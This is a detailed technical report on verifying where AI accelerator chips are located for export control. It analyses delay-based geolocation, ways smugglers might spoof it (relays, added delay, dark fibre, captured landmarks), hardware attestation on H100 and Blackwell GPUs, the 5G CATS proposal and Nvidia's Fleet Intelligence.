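According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of location checks on AI chips at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, roughly half the median error on the Nym network. Under the fibre-speed formula, a distance limit of 32 km requires a round trip of at most 0.32 ms, including the time for signing, so the landmark would have to be in the same metropolitan area and have an almost direct connection to the chip. A calibrated system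 could reach the same precision with slower replies, but it would need many measurements from nearby. Even an accuracy of 32 km would not distinguish a chip in central Singapore from one in Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait that has become a major data-centre hub.

Chips may be easier to locate than the test machines in some ways. Large AI data centres usually have better connections than volunteers' homes and offices, and a cluster of thousands of chips could justify a dedicated landmark. But data-centre firewalls commonly block outside pings, so the owner has to let the landmarks' pings through.

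The measurements also leave out the step that ties a reply to a particular chip. RIPE Atlas probes cannot run custom software, so they answered ordinary pings, as the Nym nodes did. PlanetLab clients forwarded timestamps that the landmarks had signed, but did not have to sign anything. The reported delays therefore exclude the time an accelerator would take to sign a challenge and the travel time between the accelerator and the processor that handles its network traffic.

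The owners of the test machines were not trying to deceive anyone. The researchers created most of the false claims by assigning a wrong location to a machine that answered normally over its usual connection. The exception was a small *BFT-PoLoc* test, in which eight devices in Europe and South America claimed to be in the United States and sent their traffic through VPN servers in Virginia and Texas. A state hiding accelerators could choose or build the connection and control every machine between the chip and the landmark, so error rates from volunteers' probes do not predict how often it would succeed.

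## Proxies, relays and faster links when the key stays on the chip

If nobody can copy the identity key out of the chip, even a state that controls every machine between the chip and the landmark needs the chip itself to sign each fresh challenge. The state can still disguise the route, slow the reply, speed it up or take over a landmark. How much this helps it depends mostly on how the operator judges the chip's location from the delays.

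### Proxies and relays

A proxy can defeat address lookup, but against a strict timing test it gains its user nothing. The challenge has to travel from the landmark L to the proxy P and on to the chip C, and the signature has to come back. Two sides of a triangle are together at least as long as the third:

d(L,P) + d(P,C) ≥ d(L,C)

The path through the proxy is at least as long as the direct one, so the distance limit still includes the chip's true position. According to the design note, proxies and VPNs should only widen the area where the chip could be. *BFT-PoLoc* reports that its protocol detected VPN use.

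A relay is a proxy placed near where the chip is supposed to be. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore, the relay is in the next building and the chip is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. The relay receives the challenge almost at once, but it cannot answer until the chip signs the challenge and returns the signature. That round trip to Shenzhen takes at least 26 ms over fibre, however close the relay is to the landmark.

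Relays are a bigger problem when the device has no key. In Client Presence Verification, the triangle check for web users, a machine inside the triangle can forward the landmarks' timestamps for a user who is elsewhere. Abdou and van Oorschot (2018), in *Secure Client and Server Geolocation over the Internet*, describe a partial remedy that attaches a small computing puzzle to each timestamp. If the relay passes the puzzles on to its users, the extra distance adds measurable delay. If it solves them itself, its replies slow down as more users add puzzles to the queue. This hinders a commercial VPN with many customers, but not a relay that serves one client. Requiring a chip's signature works against both kinds of relay, because neither has the key needed to compute it.

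A relay can still succeed if the operator accepts slow replies. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, simulated how much room it has. They propose building a 5G radio into the same package as the GPU and timing its replies through a private cell at the approved site. The verifier sets its threshold T so that an honest chip fails about one check in 1,000. If T_min is the fastest honest round trip and c_f the speed of light in fibre, the longest relay that can hide below the threshold is roughly

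d_hide = c_f × (T − T_min) / 2

Each millisecond between the fastest and slowest honest replies thus hides about 100 km of fibre. The simulation compared an ordinary 5G cell with one set up for short, steady delays:

| Length of fibre relay | Checks rejected, ordinary 5G | Checks rejected, low-delay 5G |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 250 km | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| 500 km | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 km | 0.4% | 100% |
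| 2,000 km | 100% | 100% |

In the ordinary cell, a device can transmit only once every 10 ms. A reply delayed by the relay often goes out in the same slot as an honest reply would, which hides the delay. Honest round trips in this cell took from 17 ms up to the threshold of 56 ms. In the low-delay cell they took 3.1 to 5.7 ms, so by the formula a relay could still span about 260 km undetected.

Repeated checks reduce that room further. A 50 km relay failed about 1% of checks in the low-delay cell, ten times the rate for honest chips. Rajaraman and colleagues would flag any chip that fails nine of its last 1,000 checks. When they replayed the simulated timings, this rule caught all 20 chips behind a 100 km relay, after a median of 374 checks, and 14 of 20 behind a 50 km relay. It flagged none of the 20 honest chips.

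These figures come from a simulated cell with a single chip 300 metres from the antenna and no other traffic. Delays in a busy cell would probably vary more, making a relay easier to hide. The researchers also tested the thresholds on the same data they used to set them, and they leave open how to set a threshold without interference from the chip's owner. An owner who slows the replies during calibration gets a looser threshold. O'Gara and colleagues list manipulated calibration as a possible attack and note that a cooperative internet provider would make it easier.

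A hard time limit based on the distance to the nearest forbidden territory limits this damage, but the ordinary 5G cell is far too slow for such a limit. A signal can travel 3,000 km and back in 20 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum, so with a 56 ms threshold the verifier could not exclude a chip 3,000 km away, even if the verifier were beside the cell's core network. With the low-delay cell, the verifier could be up to 1,410 km from the core network and still exclude such a chip.

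### Added delay

The holder can easily slow a reply by waiting before passing it on. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which Gill and colleagues used added delay to move a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection and better odds for shorter moves. Abdou and van Oorschot cite later work in which an attacker who both lengthened and shortened delays could choose its apparent position to within a few tens of kilometres. Some of the shortening was possible because ordinary pings and traceroutes (tests that list the machines along a route) do not protect their timing from manipulation. A signature over a fresh challenge prevents that kind of shortening, because nobody can send a valid reply early.

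Both results concern systems that estimate a position by inferring distance from every delay. A holder who slows the replies to some landmarks more than others therefore moves the estimate away from those landmarks. If delay sets only a strict upper limit on distance, adding delay enlarges a circle that already contained the chip, so the true position is never ruled out.

The test the operator applies to the circles also matters. IAPS notes that Gondree and Peterson, who designed a 2013 scheme for locating stored data, regarded delay attacks as irrelevant because they only checked whether the claimed site lay inside the possible region. That test is far too lenient for export control. A chip in Kaliningrad could pass as one in Gdansk by replying slowly, because a slow reply produces a large circle that includes both cities. The operator has to check instead whether the circles exclude all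 forbidden territory, so that a slow reply never clears a chip.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested a rented GPU server that the provider said was in Sofia. The researchers timed it from 30 distant reference points, and the smallest circle this gave for its location had a radius of 3,168 km. They then tried 11 false locations and could reject nine, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik. The timing was consistent with Sofia but also with much of the rest of Europe, so it would have ruled out very little for a regulator worried about Russia.

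A false location is harder to maintain the farther it is from the chip's real one. IAPS gives the example of a chip in South Africa that is registered to a site in Canada. Delaying all its replies equally would make the circle of possible locations suspiciously large. To make the chip appear to be in Canada, the holder would have to know where the landmarks are and maintain a different, consistent delay for each one. With a registry, smugglers would normally have to fake a specific, distant location like this, unless they could obtain chips registered within a few hundred kilometres of their real destination.

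IAPS also considers discarding low-confidence estimates. This could catch some added delay. As with a strict limit, though, the operator would struggle to tell deliberate delay from a bad connection.

### Private fibre and faster links

Dark fibre is installed but unused cable that its owner may lease to others. Tenants who connect their own equipment at both ends avoid the queues and detours of the public internet. IAPS estimates that one strand rents for $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Gdansk and Kaliningrad. It doubts that the price would stop even an adversary who wants to stay hidden, and many such adversaries probably already have access to private fibre.

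Researchers seem to disagree about what such a line can achieve. Avellar and Grunewald write that it could make a chip appear to be somewhere else entirely, and O'Gara and colleagues worry more about faster replies than slower ones. But *BFT-PoLoc* assumes that a dishonest device can only lengthen an honest landmark's measurement, and Alpay and Alpay say that a host cannot reduce the delay below the true propagation time.

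The two views use different baselines for the reply's speed. Dark fibre can carry the reply much faster than the public internet would, which is enough to deceive a system calibrated on public connections. The reply still travels no faster than light in glass, so it does not break the strict fibre-speed limit.

The difference matters for *BFT-PoLoc*, whose geometry requires every estimated distance to be at least as large as the true one. The paper derives this from the fact that a device can only add delay, but that is not enough when a calibrated curve is used to convert delay to distance. The curve describes the connections between the landmarks, and a private line can be more direct than almost all of them. Someone using such a line can then appear too close to every landmark without sending any reply early. Gondree and Peterson acknowledge that they assume no such private network exists.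 IAPS found that most of the literature makes the same assumption without stating it, and found no published calculation of how far dark fibre could shift an estimate.

For a rough calculation, suppose the operator has calibrated the Osaka landmark at 60 km for each millisecond of round-trip time, as in the earlier example of 600 km for 10 ms. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, and the nearest part of China is about 950 km away. An upper limit on the chip's distance from Osaka therefore rules out China as its location if that limit is below about 950 km.

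| Chip and connection | Round trip to Osaka | Calibrated limit | Fibre-speed limit | Vacuum-speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, public internet | 9.33 ms | 560 km | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai, public internet | 48.48 ms | 2,909 km | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |
| Shanghai, perfectly straight glass fibre | 13.6 ms | 816 km | 1,360 km | 2,040 km |
| Shanghai, perfectly straight path at vacuum speed | 9.1 ms | 544 km | 907 km | 1,360 km |

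With straight glass fibre, the calibrated system wrongly clears the chip in Shanghai. If signing takes no time, it also does so with a cable up to about 16% longer than the straight line, because the calibrated limit stays below 950 km as long as the round trip takes less than 15.8 ms. The strict fibre-speed limit is exactly 1,360 km for the straight cable and more for any longer one, so it never clears the chip.

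Some links are faster than glass fibre. Radio travels through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, and so does light in hollow-core fibre, which guides it through an air-filled channel. With a perfectly straight link of this kind, the chip in Shanghai would wrongly pass a check based on the fibre-speed limit. The reply has to arrive within 9.5 ms, however, which leaves only about 0.4 ms for signing, equipment and every bend in a route across the sea. A state can also choose a site closer to Osaka. From China's north-eastern corner, the round trip at vacuum speed takes 6.3 ms, which leaves about 3.2 ms for these delays.

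Laser links between satellites also carry signals at the vacuum speed of light, but the signal has to travel up to orbit and back. The round trip between Shanghai and Osaka takes at least 12 ms through a satellite 550 km above the midpoint. That is faster than glass fibre, but the distance limit calculated at fibre speed would still be 1,200 km, which is too large to clear the chip.

None of these links can beat the vacuum-speed limit, but in the table an honest customer's chip in Tokyo fails it too. When measuring from Osaka, the operator must choose between a limit that a very fast link can beat and one that an honest customer fails.

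A landmark in Tokyo removes the dilemma. China is at least about 1,090 km away, so no signal can make the round trip in less than 7.3 ms, and from Shanghai the minimum is 11.7 ms. A chip that really is across town might reply in 2 ms, which places it within 300 km even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The operator can therefore use the vacuum-speed limit, which no link can beat, and still have more than 5 ms to spare for a poor connection. For most sites, a nearby landmark is a better defence against fast links than trying to find out whether the holder is using one.

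It may sometimes help to trace the network path and ask internet providers which route the traffic took, as IAPS and the design note suggest. A route that does not match the measured delay would justify a closer look, and the design note argues that the risk of being exposed this way is one practical limit on attacks that use special infrastructure. However, a private line can join the public internet close to the landmark, so providers on the public side may see only the last few kilometres. IAPS lists reliable detection of dark fibre as an open question.

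### Sites near a border

Near a border, even a local landmark may not show which country a chip is in. A reply from a chip in Gdansk rules out Kaliningrad only if it arrives within 1 ms, assuming signals travel at fibre speed, or within 0.67 ms, assuming vacuum speed.

Alpay and Alpay's measurements suggest that this is difficult but not hopeless. In another test, they timed a rented server with a B200, a recent Nvidia accelerator, from 169 RIPE Atlas probes around the world. The fastest usable reply took 0.79 ms, which limits the distance to 79 km at fibre speed or about 118 km at vacuum speed. In Gdansk, that reading would rule out Kaliningrad only if the operator were sure that nobody was using a link faster than standard glass fibre. For a server with an older V100 accelerator, in an area with fewer probes, the smallest circle had a radius of 298 km, which is too large to help. These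 replies also did not include a signature from the GPU.

A dedicated landmark inside the data centre would do better than a volunteer's probe. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure processors attached to AI chips, says a trusted landmark very close to a device could locate it with very high precision. It adds that the landmark could itself be one of these secured devices. A signed reply within 0.1 ms would put the chip at most 15 km away, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum.

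The landmark's position then becomes the weak point, because someone could move the landmark across the border with the chips. The operator would need another way to check where it is, such as an inspection or an authenticated satellite signal. If the operator used the satellite signal, an attacker would have to make two unrelated systems show the same false location.

According to the design note, landmarks also need to be especially dense around the borders between South Korea and North Korea and between Taiwan and China. Seoul is about 50 km from North Korea, so a reply to a landmark there has to arrive within 0.5 ms at fibre speed to rule out all of North Korea. An operator could reasonably judge a large cluster just north of that border implausible and focus on China, which is much farther away.

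Many of the suspected diversions to China pass through Malaysia and Singapore. Kuala Lumpur and Singapore are far enough from China for timing to show that a chip in either city is not in China. Both are roughly 1,900 km or more from Hainan, China's southernmost large island. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal would take more than 12 ms to travel from a landmark in either city to Hainan and back, so a local chip has that long to reply.

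### Captured landmarks

An attacker who controls a landmark can make it report any delay, without changing the chip's traffic. IAPS cites a 2021 study by Jiang and colleagues in which control of a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. Reporting a false position for a landmark has a similar effect. *BFT-PoLoc* gives an example with three landmarks in which one reports a false position, and conventional triangulation places the device in Mexico when it is actually in the United States.

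Reported times that are too long or too short both distort a best-fit estimate, but only times that are too short can defeat a strict limit. If a captured landmark reports too short a time, its circle may exclude the chip's true position, and the system may clear a diverted chip. Too long a time only enlarges that landmark's circle, and the honest landmarks' circles still apply. A strict system that relies on the single fastest reply therefore depends on the landmark that reported it being trustworthy.

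If the operator expects at most two captured landmarks, it can guard against this by requiring three to separately exclude the forbidden territory, since at least one of them must still be trustworthy. *BFT-PoLoc* applies the same idea by discarding the tightest limits in each direction. The drawback is that a border site then needs several sufficiently close landmarks, and even one is hard to arrange.

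Honest landmarks can also be wrong. In the B200 test, one of the 169 probes reported a reply time of under a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its distant registered position. Alpay and Alpay attribute this to an error in the registered position. They discarded the probe because the other 168 were consistent with one another and placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre. With only two or three landmarks, it would have been much harder to tell which one was wrong.

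Keeping landmarks from being compromised depends partly on where they are. IAPS warns that Chinese military or intelligence agents could gain physical access to landmarks in China, which would give them more ways to compromise a machine than they would have over the internet. An operator who only wants to show that chips are outside China does not need landmarks there. The design note proposes running the measuring software in secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that can prove which program they are running. This makes the program harder to alter, but the operator must still protect the clock and make sure nobody moves the machine.

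Attackers could also flood landmarks with traffic to knock them offline, which would cause missing measurements rather than false ones. According to the design note, a network spread over many providers and regions should be expensive to block. Most such attacks last only hours, so the operator can repeat the check later.

### The computer beside the accelerator

An accelerator normally reaches the internet through a host, the ordinary computer in the same server. If the accelerator signs the landmark's timed challenge, the host could be anywhere. A distant host only lengthens the signal's journey, as a proxy does.

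The host's location matters when the accelerator only vouches for the host in an untimed exchange and the host then sends the timed replies itself. A holder could keep the host in Singapore and use the accelerator in Shenzhen with a different computer. The Singapore host would reply to a local landmark in under a millisecond, and the 26 ms journey to Shenzhen would not be measured because it would occur only in the untimed exchange.

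The operator therefore needs evidence that the two processors are in the same place. The accelerator's signature proves only that the host could reach it. Software on the host could time the connection between them, but the holder controls the host, so the operator would also need proof that nobody had altered that software. A product that combines both processors in one unit gives stronger evidence, if the secret used in the timing test cannot leave the unit.

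Alpay and Alpay's experiments have a similar gap. They identify a GPU without a built-in key by measuring small differences in how quickly its parts reach memory, and they argue that this fingerprint prevents a proxy from answering in the GPU's place. But in the B200 test, the probes timed a connection to an open network port, and a separate program took the fingerprint. One full measurement of the GPU takes about 2.5 seconds, which is too slow to be part of a useful timed reply because light could travel a quarter of a million kilometres through fibre and back in that time. The certificate joins the timing and fingerprint records with a cryptographic hash. This shows that nobody has changed the records since, but not that the machine that answered in 0.79 ms contained the GPU with that fingerprint.

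Even when the accelerator signs the timed challenge, the host's operating system, drivers and network card add delays that vary from one reply to the next. The operator has to allow for the slower honest replies, and a relay can go undetected if the delay it adds fits within that allowance. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore put the radio, the cryptographic engine and the GPU in a single package, so that the timed signal never passes through the host. They warn that any other arrangement leaves a connection between the radio and the key that an attacker could lengthen. Their design would require new chips and a private 5G cell at every approved site, so it doesn't help locate accelerators already in use.

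## Prototypes on AI accelerators

The accelerators now in data centres have no radio next to the identity key, so a location check on them must use attestation features that Nvidia built in for another purpose. At least one team has tried this. Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful but rudimentary prototype on H100s, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration, also on H100s. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting a US location-verification bill, refers to working prototypes in the plural.

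None of the three names the builder or gives the number of chips and landmarks, the distances calculated or the size of the errors. They also don't explain which component signed the challenge and which one the landmark timed, or mention any attempt to deceive the system. The demonstration is therefore some evidence that the exchange can run on an H100, but it can't support any figure for accuracy or security.

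Transformer adds that the landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs on Google's machines. This suggests that an operator could set up a landmark network without installing its own servers. However, a Cloud Run customer chooses a region rather than a particular machine, so the operator would have to trust Google about where each landmark is. The traffic may also cross Google's private network, and the design note based on IAPS's study advises against landmarks that depend on such networks because they can add delay. A few extra milliseconds would make the check useless in Gdansk, though they might not matter in Singapore.

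### What an H100 signs

Nvidia designed the H100's attestation for confidential computing, in which customers process private data on rented hardware without trusting its owner. A protected circuit on the chip, called the root of trust, starts the process when the power comes on. Each piece of firmware checks the next before running it, and the chip records cryptographic summaries, called measurements, of what it has loaded. The GPU's driver, running in a protected area of the server's CPU, then opens an encrypted session with the GPU and can request a signed report of the measurements.

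The request can include a fresh random number, which the GPU's signature covers. A landmark could use its challenge as that number and record when the signed report arrives. It could check the rest of the report later, outside the timed exchange. The report contains nothing about location. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which checks such reports for customers, confirms the state of the firmware but not the chip's location.

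The main difficulty is that producing the report takes time, and this time counts as slack. The accounts of the H100 demonstration give no signing time, but the earlier examples show how much time a check can afford at fibre speed:

| Time the chip takes to reply | Added to the distance limit | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 ms | 1 km | Negligible almost everywhere |
| 1 ms | 100 km | Uses up the whole allowance for ruling out Kaliningrad from Gdansk |
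| 5.5 ms | 550 km | Uses up the whole allowance for a Tokyo chip timed from Osaka |
| 19 ms | 1,900 km | Uses up the allowance for ruling out Hainan from Singapore, even with the chip next to the landmark |
| 200 ms | 20,000 km | The chip could be anywhere on Earth |

A report that takes a fifth of a second would still prove the chip's identity, but it would be too slow for its timing to show how far away the chip is. The two-stage exchange described earlier solves this by putting the slow signature first and timing a quick reply afterwards.

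The H100 already has some of the hardware for this, including a fast encryption circuit that protects data passing between the GPU and the server's processor. But the processor holds the same session key, so either could answer a challenge based on that key, and a landmark's timing would not show which one had answered. The GPU would need a separate session with the landmark, using a key that the processor never has access to.

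Avellar and Grunewald's plan for a full system includes a firmware update that gives the chip a limited interface for answering landmarks. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that he did not think this would be much work for Nvidia. He was talking about the software work, and how quickly an H100 could reply through such an interface would still have to be measured. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, an Nvidia official said that the company's own location software would come first to its newer Blackwell chips, which have more security features for attestation than the H100.

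### Linking the GPU to its server

Existing attestation may be more useful for showing which components belong together. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* checks that all the H100s in a server are running in the same protected mode and that their connections to each other, through NVSwitch chips it also checks, match the expected layout. If a landmark timed one of those GPUs, the attestation report would be evidence that the others were in the same machine, so an operator might need only one timed exchange per server.

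Intel (2026) offers a combined check of Nvidia GPUs and a confidential virtual machine, a protected software environment on the server's processor. It supports the H100 and the B200. The check could help detect a host in Singapore that replies on behalf of an accelerator in Shenzhen, because the processor's attestation could show that nobody had altered the program that times the connection between the host and the accelerator.

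The security firm CENSUS tested attestation across Intel processors and H100s on Google's cloud. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* reports that the basic guarantees worked as intended but that there were security weaknesses to address. The test did not measure distance.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, 2025) comes closer to the question of location, using attestation to check where a confidential virtual machine is running. The researchers implemented the system on Intel servers in Google's cloud and describe its overheads as practical. It would help a customer confirm that a workload is in a recognised data centre. Using it for chip exports would also require a way to tie the accelerator to the server.

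### Timing rented GPUs

Alpay and Alpay worked without any of these attestation features. They acted as a customer who suspects that a cloud provider is lying about its hardware, and rented five GPUs of different types. The B200 server did not answer ordinary pings, so they timed responses from an open network port, which placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre. For a V100, the estimate was within 270 km of the claimed site, with 167 probes responding. They attribute the difference mainly to how close the nearest probe was.

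Both tests rejected all 11 false locations that the researchers tried. If these resembled the false locations in their Sofia test, which ranged from Sydney to New York, the result suggests that the tests can rule out another continent, but it is little evidence that they would detect a chip smuggled into a neighbouring country. The 44 km and 270 km figures compare the estimates with the providers' own claims, not with independently known positions.

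Other people can check the measurements. RIPE Atlas publishes the raw timings, and the researchers recorded the measurement ID numbers in their certificates, so anyone can recalculate the B200's possible region without renting a GPU. The evidence of the chip's identity came from a separate hardware fingerprint, a method that Tee and Happel have also tried in small tests.

### The 5G CATS protocol

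5G CATS, designed at Texas A&M University, starts from a new chip rather than trying to adapt an existing one. It involves the GPU, a verifier working for the regulator, and a licensed carrier that runs a private 5G cell at the approved site. The cell's base station serves as the landmark. The exchange works as follows:

1. The chip joins the network as a 5G subscriber. The chip and the verifier exchange signed messages to agree on a session key.
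2. At a random moment, the verifier sends the chip a challenge through the base station.
3. The chip returns a short message, sealed with the session key, that contains its identity, a number specific to that check and the identity of the cell it is using.
4. The verifier checks the seal, the number and the round-trip time. It also compares the cell's identity with the carrier's own records.
5. If everything matches, the verifier sends a signed lease with an expiry time. A hardware lock in the GPU package allows computation only while the chip holds a valid lease.

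The chip makes its slow signature in the first step, so its timed reply needs only one quick encryption. Rajaraman and colleagues put the encryption time at about 10 microseconds, which adds 1 km to the distance limit, far less than radio scheduling adds.

Comparing the chip's report with the carrier's records guards against imitation base stations. An attacker in a restricted country could broadcast the identity of an approved cell, and the chip would report that identity as genuine. But the carrier would record the chip as connected to the real cell only if the attacker relayed the chip's traffic through it, which would add delay. The verifier would also use the base station's own estimate of its radio distance from the chip.

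The lease replaces a harsher rule in PowerCATS, an earlier design that sends its timing signals over power lines. PowerCATS erases the chip's key after a failed check, permanently disabling the chip. About one in 1,000 checks of legitimate chips exceeds the 5G CATS threshold, so this rule would soon disable legitimate hardware. When the researchers applied it to their simulated timings, it locked 11 of 20 legitimate chips within 1,000 checks. With leases, no legitimate chip stopped for longer than one check.

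The lease gives limited protection against a short relay. At 150 km, the low-delay cell rejected 27% of checks. If each passed check grants one lease, the relayed chip could keep computing for nearly three quarters of the time until the rule of nine failures in 1,000 checks flagged it. Whoever deploys the system decides how to respond to a flag. Cutting the radio link would not help the owner, because the chip stops when its last lease expires.

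### What the simulation included

Nobody has built a 5G CATS chip. The researchers simulated the radio link and modelled encryption time, using placeholder values instead of real authentication codes. The simulated key exchange had no identity signatures. They specified the check against the carrier's records but did not simulate it. They tested the leases by applying the rules to timings already recorded.

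Even the low-delay cell lacked two features of the proposed design, reserved transmission slots and shorter transmissions. In a trace of 20 checks, the median round trip was 3.65 ms, of which 2.27 ms came from the chip requesting a slot and waiting for permission to transmit. Reserved slots would remove that wait, but they would make relays easier to catch only to the extent that they also reduced the variation between honest replies.

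The carrier's choice of radio slot length makes a large difference:

| Radio slot length | Acceptance threshold | Relay that could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 21.10 ms | 973 km |
| 0.5 ms | 10.83 ms | 499 km |
| 0.25 ms | 5.72 ms | 260 km |
| 0.125 ms | 3.79 ms | 165 km |

The shortest slots use higher radio frequencies with less range, so the researchers placed that chip 100 metres from the antenna instead of 300. Putting 1,000 km of fibre between the verifier and the cell raised the threshold to 15.95 ms but barely changed the spread of honest reply times. A verifier can therefore raise its threshold to cover a known, steady delay without giving a relay more time to forward messages.

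A working version would need a radio, an encryption engine and a lock inside every GPU package, and the design assumes that nobody can tamper with that package. The low-delay service it relies on exists mainly in private industrial networks and a few pilots. Rajaraman and colleagues expect one cell to serve hundreds or thousands of chips. They simulated a much easier case, a single chip with a clear line of sight to the antenna.

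### Start-ups and vendors

The start-up Lucid plans to have outsiders attack its system on real accelerators. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company will equip two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute. The servers will run ordinary workloads during the tests. Lucid wants to verify where the computing takes place, what it is used for and which AI model is loaded.

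Lucid's design adds a management board that starts before the rest of the server and gives the server a hardware identity, which someone can use to audit its physical location. The GPU and the processor separately attest to the software they are running, so an obvious test is to move the GPUs and leave the board behind. Lucid's targets include detecting an unauthorised change in the GPUs' location, but its plan sets no distance or time limit for detection.

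The division of roles is the most valuable part of the project. The institute plans the attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and both must publish the results even if the system fails. The attackers may try to forge attestation, hide network routes or tamper with the hardware. Lucid has given itself 18 months and has no results yet. It says that extending the system from two servers to 100,000 accelerators is an unsolved problem and that the system is not fit for verifying a treaty.

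*The Chip Security Act* (2026), published by GeoComply with the American Security Fund, argues that existing location technology can be adapted to export controls. GeoComply sells location checks to online gambling operators and could enter this market, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. Its experience with gamblers is relevant to proxies and false addresses, but checking the location of a phone or laptop does not require proof that one particular accelerator produced the reply.

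### What each prototype tested

None of the H100 demonstration, the rented-GPU measurements, the 5G CATS simulation and Lucid's plan has yet produced a public result in which a real accelerator signs the timed challenge while someone relays it from elsewhere. Each covers a different part of that test:

| Project | Identity | Timing | Scale | Resistance to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 demonstration | Reported without details | Reported without figures | Not stated | No test reported |
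| Alpay and Alpay | Hardware fingerprint, taken separately | Real replies from the host, unsigned by the GPU | Three servers located | False locations, but no relay |
| 5G CATS | Specified, with placeholders in the simulation | Simulated | One chip per cell | Simulated fibre relays |
| Lucid | Planned | No timing target given | 16 H100s planned | Independent attack planned |

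## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence in use

Nvidia's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, already runs on far more accelerators than any of these prototypes. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia reported that it covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and announced that GPU cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. Nvidia built the service mainly to help customers keep their hardware running and has documented that function in detail, but it has published much less about how the service locates GPUs.

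### What the software collects

Fleet Intelligence consists of an online service that Nvidia hosts and an agent, a small program that customers install on their own servers. To add a server, the customer installs the agent and enters an enrolment token, a temporary code that links the server to the customer's account. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the server should appear on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes.

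The agent then sends telemetry, a stream of readings on power, temperature, utilisation, memory, network links and errors. The agent can read this information but cannot change the server's settings. Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's code under an open-source licence, so customers can check what it sends. They can also have it write the data to a local file instead. Nvidia made the free service generally available in May 2026, after testing it with early customers such as the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

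Nvidia's *Get detailed node information* shows that the service keeps a record of each server's city, country, latitude, longitude and public internet address, along with the serial number of each GPU. That is much of what BIS would need for a chip registry. However, the record has no field for the location that an export licence permits, so someone would have to add one before the service could flag a GPU in the wrong place.

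On newer chips, Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent collects a signed report on the GPU's firmware and sends it to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail. These reports do not cover location, so the location in the record comes from another source.

Support depends on the chip generation:

| Chip generation | Monitoring | Attestation |
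|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Ada Lovelace (L40, L40S) | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | No |
| Blackwell (B200) | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* documentation, which run up to version 1.9, list no extension of attestation to the older GPU generations. This is a serious gap for export control, because the United States has restricted the A100 and the H100 since 2022. Fleet Intelligence gets an H100's serial number from software on the owner's server, and the GPU does not sign it. An H100 can sign attestation reports, but Fleet Intelligence does not use them.

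Bugs have also caused the agent to misreport GPUs without any tampering. Version 1.3 fixed an error that gave several GPUs in GB200 systems, a Blackwell product, the same serial number. Before version 1.4, if the driver software could not detect one GPU in a server, the agent failed to send the initial record for the whole machine. It now reports the GPUs it can detect. An auditor would therefore need to know how many GPUs a server should contain, because a missing one may not appear in the record.

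### Where the location comes from

The claim that Fleet Intelligence uses signal delay comes from a December 2025 Reuters report. In the version published by The Standard, people familiar with the matter said Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. An Nvidia official said the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and would locate chips about as well as other internet-based services do. Tom's Hardware noted at the time that Nvidia had not formally confirmed that the software could locate hardware. Nvidia's announcement that month described a tool for monitoring GPU health and did not mention delay.

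Nvidia now describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products. But its May announcement, the release notes and the agent's published description do not mention a delay measurement. The server record has no field for a round-trip time, a distance limit or a margin of error. The *Troubleshooting* guide tells customers to ping an Nvidia server, but only to test the connection, and warns that a firewall may block the ping.

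Nvidia could still be measuring delay, because its servers could time the agent's ordinary messages without special code in the agent. It could also be looking up each monitored server's public internet address in a database. Such databases typically return a city, region, country and coordinates, the same fields that appear in the record. Nvidia might combine the two methods.

The method largely determines how easily someone could deceive the system, because a proxy can defeat address lookup but not a strict distance limit.

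Even so, delay measurements would be of little use if Nvidia had no servers near the GPU. Singapore is about 13,600 km from California, farther than any part of China. Even over a perfectly direct fibre, a signal would take 136 ms to travel from a Californian server to Singapore and back, and the distance limit calculated from that delay would include all of China. To rule out China for a GPU in Singapore or Malaysia, Nvidia would need landmarks in South-East Asia, and it has not published where its servers are.

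Nvidia's agent runs on the server's ordinary processor, so timing its messages would locate that processor and not necessarily the GPU.

### From optional tool to requirement

In December 2025 the software, then called GPU Health, was optional. Nvidia stressed that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. It had reason to, because China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned it about backdoors. Tom's Hardware pointed out that if the data exposed smuggled GPUs, Nvidia could not switch them off, but could probably use the data to trace how they had been smuggled.

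An optional tool is a weak defence against smuggling, since smugglers can decline to install it. The first sign of pressure to use Fleet Intelligence came in early November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report, computing providers in the region now had to register with it to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Providers who did not want that status could presumably still choose not to register.

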